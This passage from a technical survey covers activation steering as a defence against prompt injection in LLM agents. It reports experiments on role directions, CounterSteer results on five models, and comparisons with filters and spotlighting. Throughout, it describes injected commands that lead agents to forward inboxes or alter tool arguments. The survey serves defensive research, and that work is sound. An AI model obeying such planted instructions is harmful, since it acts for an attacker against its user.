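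Of the four rules, only excess subtraction leaves the meeting proposal unchanged. This advantage depends on the planted command having a higher projection than ordinary data. Russinovich found that on gpt-oss-20b, injected commands usually had lower userness than the text beside them. Along a direction with that property, excess subtraction would edit the wrong tokens.

Excess subtraction can also be a much stronger edit than it appears from its formula. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues set λ to 32. At that setting, a token whose projection exceeded the benign mean by 2 would end up 62 below it, far outside the normal range.

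Later designs add a gate or a mathematical constraint to protect benign text. Russinovich's *CounterSteer* uses a five-step method that includes a subtraction.

### Layer, position, dose and sign

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues steered at every layer of Llama 2 with multipliers of −1 and 1. The effects were largest at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the 13-billion-parameter model. The wedding vector worked best at the sixth layer of GPT-2-XL.

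The layer where a probe reads best may not be the best layer to steer, so the sweep is still needed. Bajwa and Poesio found that high stakes were easiest to detect at layer 20 of 32 and sycophancy at layer 19, but steering worked best for both at layers 6 to 10. Deception was the only concept whose best detection layer, 12, fell inside its best steering range. One plausible reason is that later layers must process an edit before it can change the output, while a probe benefits from all the processing that has already happened.

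Which tokens to edit depends on the purpose. To change a chatbot's general manner, Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. A defence against injection would naturally edit the tool result during prefill. Yu and colleagues could also edit only the injected span in their experiments, because they had planted it. A defender doesn't know where the attack is, so they have to edit the whole tool result, find suspicious tokens and edit those, or edit the pre-action token.

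Doses from different papers are hard to compare because the units differ. Bajwa and Poesio scale each vector so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation for text without the behaviour to the average for text with it. Li and colleagues measure the dose in standard deviations of the activations along the direction. Sadeghi and Becker use a fraction of the length of the token's activation vector. Some conversion is necessary because the scale of raw activations varies widely between models. In the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per entry within a group was about 0.01 for Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 for Google's Gemma.

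Steering too strongly can make a model's answers worse. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose with steering strength and then fell, because a strongly steered model more often answered "I have no comment", which is never false but is uninformative. Stronger steering also makes the text less coherent. When Bajwa and Poesio steered for sycophancy with the difference in means, another language model rated the coherence of the replies from 1 to 10. On familiar kinds of question, the rating was 9.67 at a coefficient of 0.5, 2.88 at 1 and 1.00 at 2.

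Whether a defence adds or subtracts a steering vector depends on which group came first in the subtraction that produced it. Yu and colleagues point their role direction toward instructions and their behavioural direction toward hijacked runs, so a defence has to subtract either one.

### Controls for a steering claim

A drop in attack success after an edit may have nothing to do with the direction used. An injection has to affect several steps before the agent makes the harmful call, and any disturbance can interrupt that process. The first control is therefore an edit of equal size in a random direction.

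Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward saying that they did not know an answer. On questions where the model was wrong and its answers varied between attempts, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 1 to 9 points. But steering harder along the random direction also changed many of these uncertain answers and few of the confident ones. Strong steering in a random direction might likewise stop borderline attacks.

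Yu and colleagues ran this control on 240 attacks in the Slack environment. Without an edit, 34.6% succeeded. A behavioural direction fitted on other Slack runs reduced this to 21.2%. A random direction left it almost unchanged, as did an edit at layer 8, far below the layers where they had seen strong effects. They also tested the position of the edit in a separate set of 96 runs on Qwen-2.5-7B. Editing the pre-action token lowered attack success from 84.4% to 31.3%, while the same edit at a random token lowered it only to 83.3%.

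Reversing the sign is another check. If subtracting a direction makes an agent resist injected instructions, adding it should make the agent more likely to obey them. The lack of an opposite effect doesn't always count against the direction, though. Bajwa and Poesio steered only texts that lacked the behaviour, so a negative coefficient was meant to reduce something already absent, and the results followed no consistent pattern. In one test of deception, the model's tendency to call a transcript deceptive rose at coefficients of both −2 and +2. In an agent experiment, the reversed edit is informative only on runs where the attack failed before the edit, since the edit can't make a successful attack more successful.

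The data for the final test must also be new. A researcher who tries 32 layers and six doses has 192 settings to choose from, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. Panickssery and colleagues kept back 50 questions per behaviour when they built their vectors, but they also used those questions to pick the layer. Sadeghi and Becker were stricter in their search for directions better than the difference in means, choosing the direction on one half of their held-out data and measuring its advantage on the other. Yu and colleagues fixed the direction and all settings before evaluation, and in some tests also left out an entire family of attacks.

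Zou and colleagues add two more demanding experiments. Removing the activity along a direction tests whether a behaviour depends on it, and restoring the activity tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. In their scheme, the link between userness and attack success on gpt-oss-20b counts as a correlation, the weakest of four kinds of evidence.

Finally, a test of a defence has to look at the agent's tool calls, because steering can change a model's answers about a situation without changing its behaviour much. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B toward seeing high stakes in real conversations about everyday topics. When asked whether a conversation was high-stakes, the model shifted its answer by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes examples. But when it wrote replies under the same steering, the replies' rating for high-stakes content rose only from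 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. Steering could likewise make an agent describe Bob's command as untrusted data without stopping it from forwarding the inbox.

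## Does moving text along a role direction change whether the model obeys it?

The correlations on gpt-oss-20b don't show whether the role score affects obedience or only accompanies something else that does. Steering can test this because it changes the activations without changing the text. If userness contributes to obedience, pushing the activations for Bob's planted command toward "user" should make the agent follow the command more often, and pushing them toward "tool" should make the agent ignore it.

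Researchers have found that moving text along a role direction changes whether gpt-oss-20b obeys it, but they have not found this effect on Qwen3-30B. On Qwen-2.5-7B, steering along a role direction made attacks in simple prompts less successful but had almost no effect on attacks against an agent in AgentDojo. Behavioural directions worked better in AgentDojo, although part of their advantage may come from the data used to fit them.

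### Two informal tests with opposite results

Mogford tested steering in June 2026 on the attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. Each of the 16 harmful requests was paired with two versions of forged reasoning, one in the model's clipped style and one reworded in ordinary prose. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 75% of the time in the clipped style and 25% of the time when reworded.

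Mogford steered along the role probe's direction for "reasoning", which changed the role score but not the outcome. When steering brought both the original-style and reworded versions to a reasoning score of about 93%, the original still succeeded 75% of the time and the reworded version 25%. Steering along a random vector changed neither the score nor the outcome.

Mogford concluded from this that the role score has no influence, but withdrew the conclusion after running a positive control, which is a test that should produce an effect if the method works. The control used a behavioural direction, the difference in activations between attacks that had succeeded and attacks that the model had refused. Pushing the reworded attacks toward compliance lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, when it should have raised it. Pushing the original attacks toward refusal lowered theirs from 75%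 to 62%. With 16 requests, those changes amount to one and two cases. Since even this direction barely changed the outcome, the failure of the role direction doesn't show whether the role score has any influence.

Mogford then tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another instead of adding a vector. Replacing the original forgery's activations with those of its reworded version at layers 8, 12 and 16 cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size to the activations had the same effect. Amplifying only the part of the difference that the role probe measures did no better than amplifying a random part. Any large disturbance seems to break this attack, so the drop can't be attributed to role.

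In a reply to Mogford, charlescye, who co-wrote the role-confusion paper, reported a similar experience. He said his team's first steering results were good but turned out not to be robust, and the team did little further testing.

In August, Zhang, Lee and Park described a much larger effect in a blog post that Russinovich cites. They used the agent attack, in which gpt-oss-20b has to summarise a web page containing a command to send data to an outsider. They put the command in the middle of a Wikipedia article, after a plain-text label that attributed it to the user in one version of the page and to a tool in the other. The labels imitated the tags of other models, so gpt-oss-20b would not have read them as its own tags.

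They recorded the activations of the command's tokens at layer 11 and subtracted the mean for the tool version from the mean for the user version. Then they added multiples of this difference while the agent ran. Adding a vector less than half as long as the activation vector brought userness close to 100% at layer 14, and subtracting it did the same for toolness. As they steered harder toward "user", attack success rose from nearly 0 to nearly 80%. Steering toward "tool" brought it down to nearly 0. They ran 50 attempts at each steering strength, and 20 at each strength for a random vector.

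The rise in attack success is better evidence than the drop to zero. Mogford's patching showed that a large random change can stop an attack, so the drop might only mean that the edit damaged the command's representation. Such damage is unlikely to make an agent complete a multi-step theft when it would otherwise have ignored the command.

### Why the two vectors behaved differently

Zhang, Lee and Park explain the disagreement partly by how each vector was made. Mogford's vector came from a probe's weights, which are fitted to classify text and often steer badly, while theirs was a difference in means. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mogford's positive control directly compared successful attacks with refused ones and also had almost no effect.

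The attacks also differed. Rewording forged reasoning changes many things at once, most of them outside the role directions, and Zhang, Lee and Park suggest that a single axis may not capture a property as varied as style. Their two pages contained the same command and differed only in the label before it, so one vector could capture most of the difference. A comment under their post, apparently from the role-confusion team, mentions five people who tried steering without success, all on the imitated-reasoning attack.

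The same feature limits what their result shows. The difference between two versions of one page contains everything that the label changed in the command's activations, including how prominent the command became. Adding it back partly recreates the version in which the command came from the user. The experiment shows for the first time that the label's effect on obedience passes through the command's activations, but not that the relevant part is a general sense of role. They don't report a test of one vector on many unrelated commands, which would be more informative. Russinovich describes his work as the first controlled version of this test to use held-out data and to check that the model can still do its job.

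### Reading authority without format cues

Yu and colleagues ran their controlled tests mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B. Their role direction separates commands that the user wants carried out from the same commands in a note to be summarised. The role tags are the same in both cases, so the direction measures something slightly different from userness.

They first had to show that a probe could read this distinction without relying on punctuation. In their strictest test, they reversed the relationship between role and quotation marks from the training set to the test set. For example, if quoted commands usually had authority in the training set, they usually lacked it in the test set. A probe that had only learned to detect quotation marks would misclassify most of the test set.

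The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only seven surface features, such as length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508, close to chance. The probe also reached 0.951 and 0.943 on phrasings absent from its training data, so it had not just memorised the words "execute" and "summarize".

However, the probe read the pre-action token, the last one before the model acts. At that point, the model is about to execute the command if the user asked for that, and to write a summary otherwise. A direction that separates the two cases could therefore reflect either the command's authority or the model's next action.

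### Swapping one component of the activation

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Yu and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts. In one pair, the donor prompt was "Show me the weather in Reykjavik now" and the recipient was "Could you compute 24 plus 76?" The model had to answer with a tool name, "weather" or "calc". They ran the recipient prompt, replaced part of its activation at the last token with the donor's, and checked whether the answer changed from "calc" to "weather".

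Let h be the recipient's vector, g the donor's vector and d the role direction, with length 1. Swapping only the role component gives

h′ = h + [(g − h) · d] d.

The result has the donor's projection onto d and keeps everything else from the recipient. The opposite swap keeps the recipient's projection and takes everything else from the donor:

h″ = g − [(g − h) · d] d.

For example, let d = (1, 0, 0), with a recipient at (1, 4, 2) and a donor at (5, 0, 1). Swapping the role component gives (5, 4, 2), and swapping everything else gives (1, 0, 1).

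They tested 100 pairs at each layer. The table gives the share in which the model switched to the donor's tool.

| Layer | Whole vector | Role component only | Everything except the role component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

At layers 18 to 22, the role direction alone, one of thousands, produced most of the effect of replacing the whole vector. The role component also accounted for 81 to 83% of the change in the gap between the two tools' logits, so the result doesn't depend on where the answer flips.

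Yu and colleagues call the delay between reading and control a gap between readability and actionability. In an easier test, a probe could read the role perfectly by layer 4, yet swapping the role component had no effect on the chosen tool until layer 18. But at layers 8 to 16, replacing the entire vector had no effect either (first column of the table). The recipient's request was still intact at the earlier tokens, and later layers could copy it to the last token again through attention. The zeros in the early layers therefore show that any edit to the last token comes too early there, but not that the model ignores role at those depths.

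In the late layers, the role direction must reflect something besides authority. The donor and recipient prompts in each pair are both ordinary user requests with full authority, but they call for different tools. For example, one asks about the weather and the other asks for a sum. If the direction measured only authority, the two prompts would have nearly the same projection onto it, and swapping that component would change almost nothing. Instead, the swap changed the tool in 82 to 98% of cases. By layer 18, the direction may represent the action the model is about to take as much as the source of the instruction.

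Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't isolate role, and that an edit can work through a pathway the unedited model doesn't use. The experiment shows that tool choice is sensitive to this direction, but not that the model normally uses the direction to choose a tool.

### From tool names to attacks

Yu and colleagues got partial protection from using the role direction as a defence in simple prompts. They applied excess subtraction at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, with λ = 32, to prompts that contained an injected command. Attack success fell from 46% to 26%, and the model still completed every benign task. On the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attack success fell from 34% to 28%, which could be due to chance.

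On the larger model, the reduction was mostly in obedience to blunt orders, such as a command to reply with the word "INJECTED". The same edit worked when the attacker tried to change an argument of a tool call. With six simulated tools, the model used the attacker's argument in 12.4% of cases, down from 88.2% without the edit, and its accuracy on benign arguments fell by only about one point.

To test realistic attacks, they used AgentDojo, first swapping whole activations between pairs of Slack runs. Both runs in a pair had the same user task and tool output layout, but the agent had followed the injection in one and resisted it in the other. At layer 20, activations from hijacked runs raised attack success in resisted runs to 65.4%, compared with about 6% for random replacements. The reverse swap lowered attack success in hijacked runs to 15.2%. Something in the activations at that point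 strongly influences whether the agent obeys, but whole activations contain much more than role.

The next experiment tested where an edit has to be applied. The direction was behavioural, fitted on runs where the model was hijacked and runs where it resisted, so the experiment doesn't test role itself. Each model faced the same 96 attacks under every condition.

| Position of the edit | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
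|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Pre-action token | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Injected span | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random token | 83.3% | 82.3% |

Editing the pre-action token or the injected span cut attack success by 50 to 56 percentage points, while editing a random token cut it by about one. No attack that had failed before the edit succeeded after it. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe performed better at the pre-action token (AUROC 0.972) than on the injected span (0.842), but editing the span stopped slightly more attacks, so the position where the probe performs best is not clearly the best one to edit.

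For each model, Yu and colleagues compared the role direction with a random one on 240 other attacks in the Slack environment. The role direction did no better.

| Direction removed | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 32.5% |
| Random | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Role | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Behavioural, fitted on Slack runs | 21.2% | 19.5% |

The role direction may have failed only because it was fitted outside the Slack environment, so its failure doesn't show that obedience is independent of role. It came from short artificial prompts, while the behavioural direction came from other runs in the same Slack environment as the test. A behavioural direction fitted in AgentDojo's office suite also left attacks in Slack near the baseline, at 32.2%. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to fit a role direction on Slack messages with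 and without authority and test it on Slack attacks.

It is also unclear how much excess subtraction changed the attacked runs. If few of them exceeded the benign average along the role direction, the edit would have left most of them untouched, and we could learn little from the result about what happens when the role component changes.

### One model responds and another doesn't

Russinovich steered gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B along a role axis running from "tool" to "user". On gpt-oss-20b, this steering alone changed the attack success rate. On Qwen3-30B, it had no effect at a matched dose, although steering along a behavioural direction did. These results are consistent with the correlations he found on the same two models.

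On gpt-oss-20b, however, the role axis and the behavioural direction partly overlap, so steering along one also moves the activations along the other. The edit could reduce obedience because it changes the model's sense of role, or because it also moves the activations along a separate direction that controls obedience. The overlap suggests that gpt-oss-20b follows injected text partly because it represents that text as coming from a user.

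Russinovich's null result on Qwen3-30B depends on a role axis taken from a probe. A difference in means between user and tool versions of the same text, like the one Zhang, Lee and Park used, might work better. Still, the lack of a correlation and the lack of a steering effect are separate reasons to doubt that this role reading governs obedience on Qwen3-30B. Russinovich has no usable measurement of the role axis for the three other models in his study.

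He also tested a "prohibition" direction that cleanly separated attacks in held-out data and passed every check that didn't involve an intervention. Steering along it left the attack success rate essentially unchanged, at 0.299 against 0.303. He concludes that the direction encodes the outcome of the decision, not its cause.

Editing a direction may not change whether an attack succeeds, even if the direction was fitted on behaviour and separates successful from failed attacks well. Suppose the model's refusal to forward Bob's inbox is determined by layer 15, and layer 18 stores a record of the refusal so that the reply can mention it. A probe at layer 18 would separate followed from refused commands almost perfectly. Erasing the record might change how the reply describes the email, but it wouldn't change what the agent does, because that was already determined by layer 15.

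Russinovich therefore uses a direction only if subtracting it makes the model follow fewer injections and adding it makes the model follow more. Llama-3.1-8B's behavioural direction clearly met the second condition, as adding it raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%.

### When the system and the user disagree

Conflicts between the system text and the user's request allow a similar test without an attacker. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions that a program can check, such as a request for JSON and a request for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system text in 10% of these conflicts. A probe on the activations at the last input token predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier given only the type of conflict and how each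 instruction was phrased reached 0.80, so the activations added 0.17.

They then steered the model toward following the system on four of the conflicts. They counted only coherent replies, because strong steering can produce repetitive text that passes a format check by accident. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised system compliance from 13.2% to only 15.6%, and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four probes, each fitted to one conflict, raised compliance to 53.0%. None of the four probes came close to that on its own at the same strength. Averaging may have cancelled what was specific to each conflict, much as averaging over topics cancels what is specific to each topic in a difference in means.

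In two of the four conflicts, the improvement depended on which instruction came from the system. The experiment ran each conflict twice, with the two instructions swapped between the system and the user. For JSON against plain text, compliance reached 85% in one arrangement and stayed near zero in the other. Past against present tense showed the same pattern, with 95% in one arrangement. A vector that strengthened the authority of the system text should have helped in both arrangements. In these two conflicts, it seems to have pushed the model toward one kind of output, whoever asked for it. The other two conflicts, over lists and greetings, improved in both arrangements, so the vector doesn't only push the model toward certain outputs.

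An earlier study of such conflicts, *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), had more discouraging results. It found that the activations encode a conflict and its resolution early, and that conflicts between the system and the user occupy a different subspace from conflicts involving social cues, such as an appeal to consensus. But its steering vectors strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed inclined to follow, regardless of source, instead of restoring the system's authority. Random vectors also increased compliance. If an experiment had measured only compliance with the system text, this general effect could have been mistaken for greater respect for the system.

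*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* (2026) tests steering against injected instructions that replace the original task. The study adds injections with different payloads to a benchmark and fits a linear probe at each layer to tell whether the model is carrying out its original task or the injected one. The signal the probes detected generalised across models, injection templates and payloads, and to established test sets including StruQ. A single steering vector derived from this signal made the models keep to their original task significantly more often, while preserving their general ability to follow instructions.

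This is evidence that one direction can influence which task a model carries out. But the direction comes from comparing two groups that differ in what the model does, not in who wrote the instruction. It could therefore work without changing the model's sense of role, for instance by strengthening whatever task came first.

### Cause, correlate or consequence

A role direction causes obedience if changing the activations along it, while keeping the text fixed, changes how often the model obeys. It is a correlate if something else drives both those activations and obedience, and a consequence if it reflects an earlier computation that determined whether the model would obey. The same direction can fall into different categories at different layers or in different models.

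The evidence that userness affects whether the model obeys a command is strongest on gpt-oss-20b. Userness on the command's tokens predicts the attack's success before the model generates anything, two groups changed the success rate by steering along a user–tool direction, and Zhang, Lee and Park moved it both up and down. It is still uncertain whether the role itself causes the effect or something that overlaps with it, such as the prominence of the command. A more specific experiment would start with an attack whose wording raises userness and then cancel only that increase. If the success rate fell back to its level without the wording, while an equally large random edit did not change it, the attack would have worked by raising userness.

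The tests by Yu and colleagues contain the clearest example of a role direction that correlates with hijacking but gives almost no control over it. They applied their direction, without refitting it, to 192 AgentDojo runs, half of them hijacked. At layer 20 it separated hijacked from resisted runs with an AUROC of 0.727. But removing the excess along the direction at that layer left attack success in Slack almost unchanged, at 33.8% compared with 34.6% without the edit.

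The token position and layer at which a direction is read help show whether it is a consequence of the model's decision. A reading taken on the tokens of Bob's command during prefill can't result from anything the agent has written. At the pre-action token, the model has processed the whole input, and by the late layers it may already have selected its next call. A direction fitted there can describe the pending action, as the swaps between weather and sums suggest. Editing that direction may still redirect the agent if later layers depend on it, so it can be useful for defence even if it explains little about why the model followed the injected command. Changing Russinovich's prohibition direction didn't change the decision, which makes that direction less useful for defence.

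On Qwen3-30B, the measured role reading neither predicted nor controlled obedience, so none of the three labels fits it. To choose a direction, a defender therefore has to steer the particular model along each candidate and count the harmful tool calls. It isn't enough that a direction separates user text from tool text, or even successful attacks from failed ones.

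## How does steering every tool result work as a defence?

Russinovich of Microsoft Azure designed CounterSteer, a fixed procedure for finding a direction in a model's activations that changes behaviour and turning it into a defence. For each model, he finds a direction by comparing injections the model followed with injections it resisted, and keeps it only if steering along it changes how often the model obeys injections. The defence then subtracts that direction from the activations at every token of every tool result, whether or not the result contains an attack.

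On AgentDojo, the edit lowered the compromise rate of five open-weights models from 10–49% to 0.6–8%. The models still completed 93–100% as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. Almost all of this evidence comes from a single preprint from September 2026, and nobody appears to have replicated the results yet.

### Sorting attacks by their outcome

Russinovich starts with a task that involves a tool result, such as summarising Bob's email, and writes many versions of the injected command. The versions differ in voice, requested action and claimed authority, which ranges from none to an explicit statement that the command replaces earlier instructions. In some versions, the user has told the agent to follow whatever the retrieved text says. Without these cases of delegated authority, the resulting direction did not generalise. For gpt-oss-20b, 24 tasks with 24 versions each gave 576 runs.

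For each run, he averages the activations over the command's tokens to get one vector. He then groups the runs by whether the model followed or resisted the command.

Attacks succeed more often on some tasks than on others, so directly comparing the commands a model followed with those it resisted would mix the effect of obedience with that of subject matter. Suppose we replace each vector with a single invented number, where emails score 10, web pages score 2, and following a command adds 1 to either. The model follows three of four commands in emails but only one of four in web pages. The followed group (11, 11, 11, 3) averages 9, and the resisted group (10, 2, 2, 2) averages 4. Only 1 point of that 5-point difference comes from obedience, and the other 4 arise because most of the followed commands were in emails.

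To remove this effect, Russinovich subtracts from each vector the average of all runs with the same task, requested action and delegation setting. In the example, the average is 10.75 for emails and 2.25 for web pages. After the subtraction, the followed group averages 0.375 and the resisted group −0.375, and the remaining difference comes entirely from obedience. At each layer, he takes the difference between the adjusted groups' means as a candidate direction.

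The subtraction does not remove the effect of a command's wording, because wording varies among runs of the same task. If firm commands succeed more often than mild ones, the direction will partly measure firmness. It may then miss commands that succeed without sounding firm.

### Screening, then steering both ways

Russinovich uses two checks to narrow down the candidates. First, he fits the direction separately on non-overlapping parts of the data and compares the results by cosine similarity, with a reference value of 0.70. Second, he leaves one level of claimed authority out of the fit and tests whether the direction still separates followed from resisted commands at that level, with a reference AUROC of 0.65. All the commands in this second test make the same kind of claim, so a direction that only separated firm wording from mild wording would not pass.

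This stage eliminates most candidates, but the reference values aren't strict requirements. The direction he deployed on GLM-4.5-Air, the largest of the five models at about 106 billion parameters, had a similarity of only 0.31 to 0.33, but he kept it because it passed the next test.

To pass the two-way steering test, subtracting the direction must reduce obedience and adding it must increase obedience. Russinovich ran the test on attacks not used to fit the direction, at steering strengths that left the agent able to work. Adding the direction raised attack success by 11 to 22 percentage points on gpt-oss-20b, by 14 points on Qwen3-30B, and from 62% to 83% on GLM-4.5-Air. Llama-3.1-8B also passed both parts of the test. On Google's Gemma-4-31B, every attack in the test already succeeded without steering, so an increase was impossible, and Russinovich accepted the direction based on the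 reduction alone.

The increases in attack success are the stronger evidence, since damage alone is unlikely to cause them. Random directions of matching size did not raise attack success in any of his measurements. The prohibition direction and the role axis on Qwen3-30B both failed at this stage.

Finally, he refits the successful direction on the full set of tasks and searches for the layers and dose to use. Recording the activations and fitting the direction took about one hour for Gemma-4-31B and 2.3 hours for Llama-3.1-8B, each on a single GPU machine. Testing takes most of the time. The whole process took a day for Llama-3.1-8B, the last model he fitted.

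### What happens to each token

CounterSteer uses subtraction with rescaling. At each steered layer, it replaces a token's vector h with

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖.

Here d is the model's direction at that layer, with length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the fitting data's projections onto d. The dose α is the number of standard deviations to subtract. For example, with σ = 0.5 and α = 4, the edit subtracts 2 along d.

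Rescaling restores the vector's original length ‖h‖, so the edit changes only its direction. Subtracting the same amount turns a long vector less than a short one. If a token's vector is at right angles to d, subtracting 2 units along d turns it by about 22 degrees when its length is 5 and about 11 degrees when its length is 10.

Russinovich steers three layers in each model:

| Model | Direction | Dose α | Layers |
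|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Behavioural and role, blended 8 to 1 | 8.06 | 12, 16, 20 |
| Qwen3-30B | Behavioural | 12 | 8, 20, 32 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Behavioural | 8 | 4, 28, 36 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Behavioural | 8 | 20, 24, 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Behavioural | 5 | 12, 16, 20 |

The doses can't be compared across models because each model has its own σ. GLM-4.5-Air's dose uses a scale borrowed from a different fit, and would be about 17 to 18 on the model's own scale. The blend for gpt-oss-20b includes the role direction because steering along it changes obedience on that model. Russinovich lists adding it as one of three points where he relied on his own judgement rather than the procedure.

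In the email task, the edit changes all three messages during prefill and adds almost no time. On gpt-oss-20b, prefill took 0.181 seconds with the edit and 0.182 without it, and generation speed was the same. If an input contains no tool result, the output is identical to the unmodified model's.

### A dose in place of a detector

CounterSteer applies the same steering to every tool result, including Bob's message, the two harmless emails and every web page, so Bob can't avoid it by rewording his message. By contrast, a filter that looks for injections classifies each tool result as an attack or not. If Bob words his message so that the filter misses it, the message reaches the model with no protection.

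Bob can still look for a command that works despite the edit. The edit has a fixed strength, and the agent may obey a command that shifts the activations further along the direction than the edit shifts them back, or one that works through some other part of the activations. The edit's strength therefore sets how sensitive the defence is, much as a threshold does for a filter, although a command that gets through has still had to overcome the edit.

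On AgentDojo, protection improved gradually as the steering dose rose. The compromise rate of gpt-oss-20b was 47.5% without steering, 31.1% at a dose of 3, 14.7% at 5.5 and 8.5% at the deployed dose of 8.06. Protection was much more sensitive to dose in a test where injected web pages tried to change an argument of a legitimate call. Cutting the dose by a fifth raised attack success from 10% to 60% of 52 cases. A far weaker dose was worse than no defence, with 92% of attacks succeeding compared with 81% when there was no defence.

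A higher dose makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. On Qwen3-30B, raising the dose from 12 to 14 cut the compromise rate from 0.094 to 0.033 but more than tripled the loss of benign utility, so Russinovich stopped at 12.

### Results on five models

Russinovich selected 180 of AgentDojo's 629 security cases, from all four workspaces, and used the same 180 for every model and defence. He ran each model with and without attacks, both with and without the defence. The runs without attacks, on about 55 user tasks, give the benign utility.

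| Model | Compromise rate, undefended | Compromise rate, CounterSteer | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.475 | 0.079 | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.489 | 0.072 | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.239 | 0.006 | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.222 | 0.056 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.100 | 0.050 | 100% |

The edit blocked far more attacks than it enabled. On Gemma-4-31B, it blocked 42 of the 43 attacks that had succeeded without it and enabled no new ones. The result was weakest on Llama-3.1-8B, where the edit blocked 11 attacks and enabled 2, reducing the number of successful attacks from 18 to 9. This model completes only about a quarter of the user tasks, so its compromise rate may be low partly because it also fails at many of the attackers' tasks.

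All 14 attacks that still succeeded on gpt-oss-20b involved delegated authority. No attack succeeded in the other 141 cases with a usable result, whereas 39% succeeded without a defence. Russinovich decided to separate the delegated-authority cases only after seeing which attacks survived, but his rule for doing so depends only on the user's request and applies equally to every defence.

The measured compromise rates depend partly on how much an agent can write per turn, because a low limit can cut off a hijacked agent before it does any harm. When Russinovich raised the limit from 768 tokens to 4,096, the undefended compromise rate of gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.36 to 0.47 on the same 172 cases. The published rates use the higher limit, or 8,192 tokens for GLM-4.5-Air, but they may still be slightly too low.

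The other feature concerns the utility of gpt-oss-20b, which sometimes writes unusual space and dash characters that cause AgentDojo's checkers to mark a correct answer as wrong. Russinovich converted these characters to ordinary ones in all four conditions before scoring. Without the conversion, benign utility would be 85.2% instead of 94.4%. The unusual characters might affect a program that processes the reply, though a person reading it wouldn't notice them.

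Security results were similar on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with open-ended tasks. The compromise rate fell from 0.393 to 0.031 on gpt-oss-20b, from 0.482 to 0.021 on Qwen3-30B, and from 0.156 to 0.067 on GLM-4.5-Air. But GLM-4.5-Air kept only 78.8% of its benign utility, so steering can reduce utility on harder tasks even though it didn't on AgentDojo.

Russinovich also built four test sets of single tasks, which embed attacks in tool logs or Wikipedia articles. On both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, web-page commands that called for a new tool succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and in none of 52 cases with it. Coverage of the other models is less complete, and some results are poor. When GLM-4.5-Air worked over several turns with tools absent from the fitting data, the edit reduced the hijack success rate only from 95% to 78%. On Llama-3.1-8B, every attempt to change an argument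 through a web page succeeded without a defence, and no dose gave a workable one. The five models in the table are therefore not all protected against the same attacks.

### Ruling out security by inaction

Russinovich also tested a filter that removes most of an agent's tools before it starts work. On gpt-oss-20b, no attack succeeded in 176 cases, but benign utility was 10.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the filter left a median of 2 tools out of about 11, and the agent made no tool call in 20 of 41 ordinary tasks where it had previously made one.

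The capability guard rejects a defence that gains security by making the model take no action more often. The defended model's rate of taking no action under attack must not exceed the undefended model's rate without an attack. In one test on gpt-oss-20b, the defended rate was 11.5% and the undefended rate was 17.7%, so the defence passed.

The rule needs a different form when the undefended model always acts, because a single failure would then break it. Russinovich set no limit in advance for these tests. He reported the failure rates, which never exceeded 5.8%, and read each failed output. In the worst test on gpt-oss-20b, the model took no action in 3 of 52 cases. It got stuck repeating itself in two of them, and it did not refuse the user's task in any of the three.

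The guard ruled out a dose of 16 on Qwen3-30B because benign utility fell by 39 percentage points, even though the compromise rate was only 0.011. But a model that calls the right tools and writes worse summaries would still pass the guard, so it must be paired with a separate measure of the work's quality.

### Filters and prompts on the same cases

Most existing defences change the text the model reads rather than its activations. Spotlighting puts markers around retrieved text and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. A prompt sandwich repeats the user's task after the tool result, and a reminder adds a short warning to the prompt. Microsoft (2025) lists spotlighting and hardened system prompts among the preventive layers of its defence, alongside detection tools.

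Filters are small classifiers that scan each tool message and remove it if it looks like an injection. Russinovich tested Meta's PromptGuard-2, PIGuard and a detector built on the language model DeBERTa. He also tested CachePrune, which removes parts of the stored keys and values during prefill. The table shows the results for each defence running alone on the 180 cases with gpt-oss-20b. The last column is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task, which was 55% without a defence.

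| Defence | Compromise rate | Benign utility | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterSteer | 0.091 | 90.6% | 72% |
| CachePrune | 0.216 | 88.7% | 69% |
| Reminder | 0.273 | 88.7% | 57% |
| Prompt sandwich | 0.316 | 88.2% | 61% |
| Spotlighting | 0.420 | 92.5% | 62% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 0.205 | 100% | 31% |
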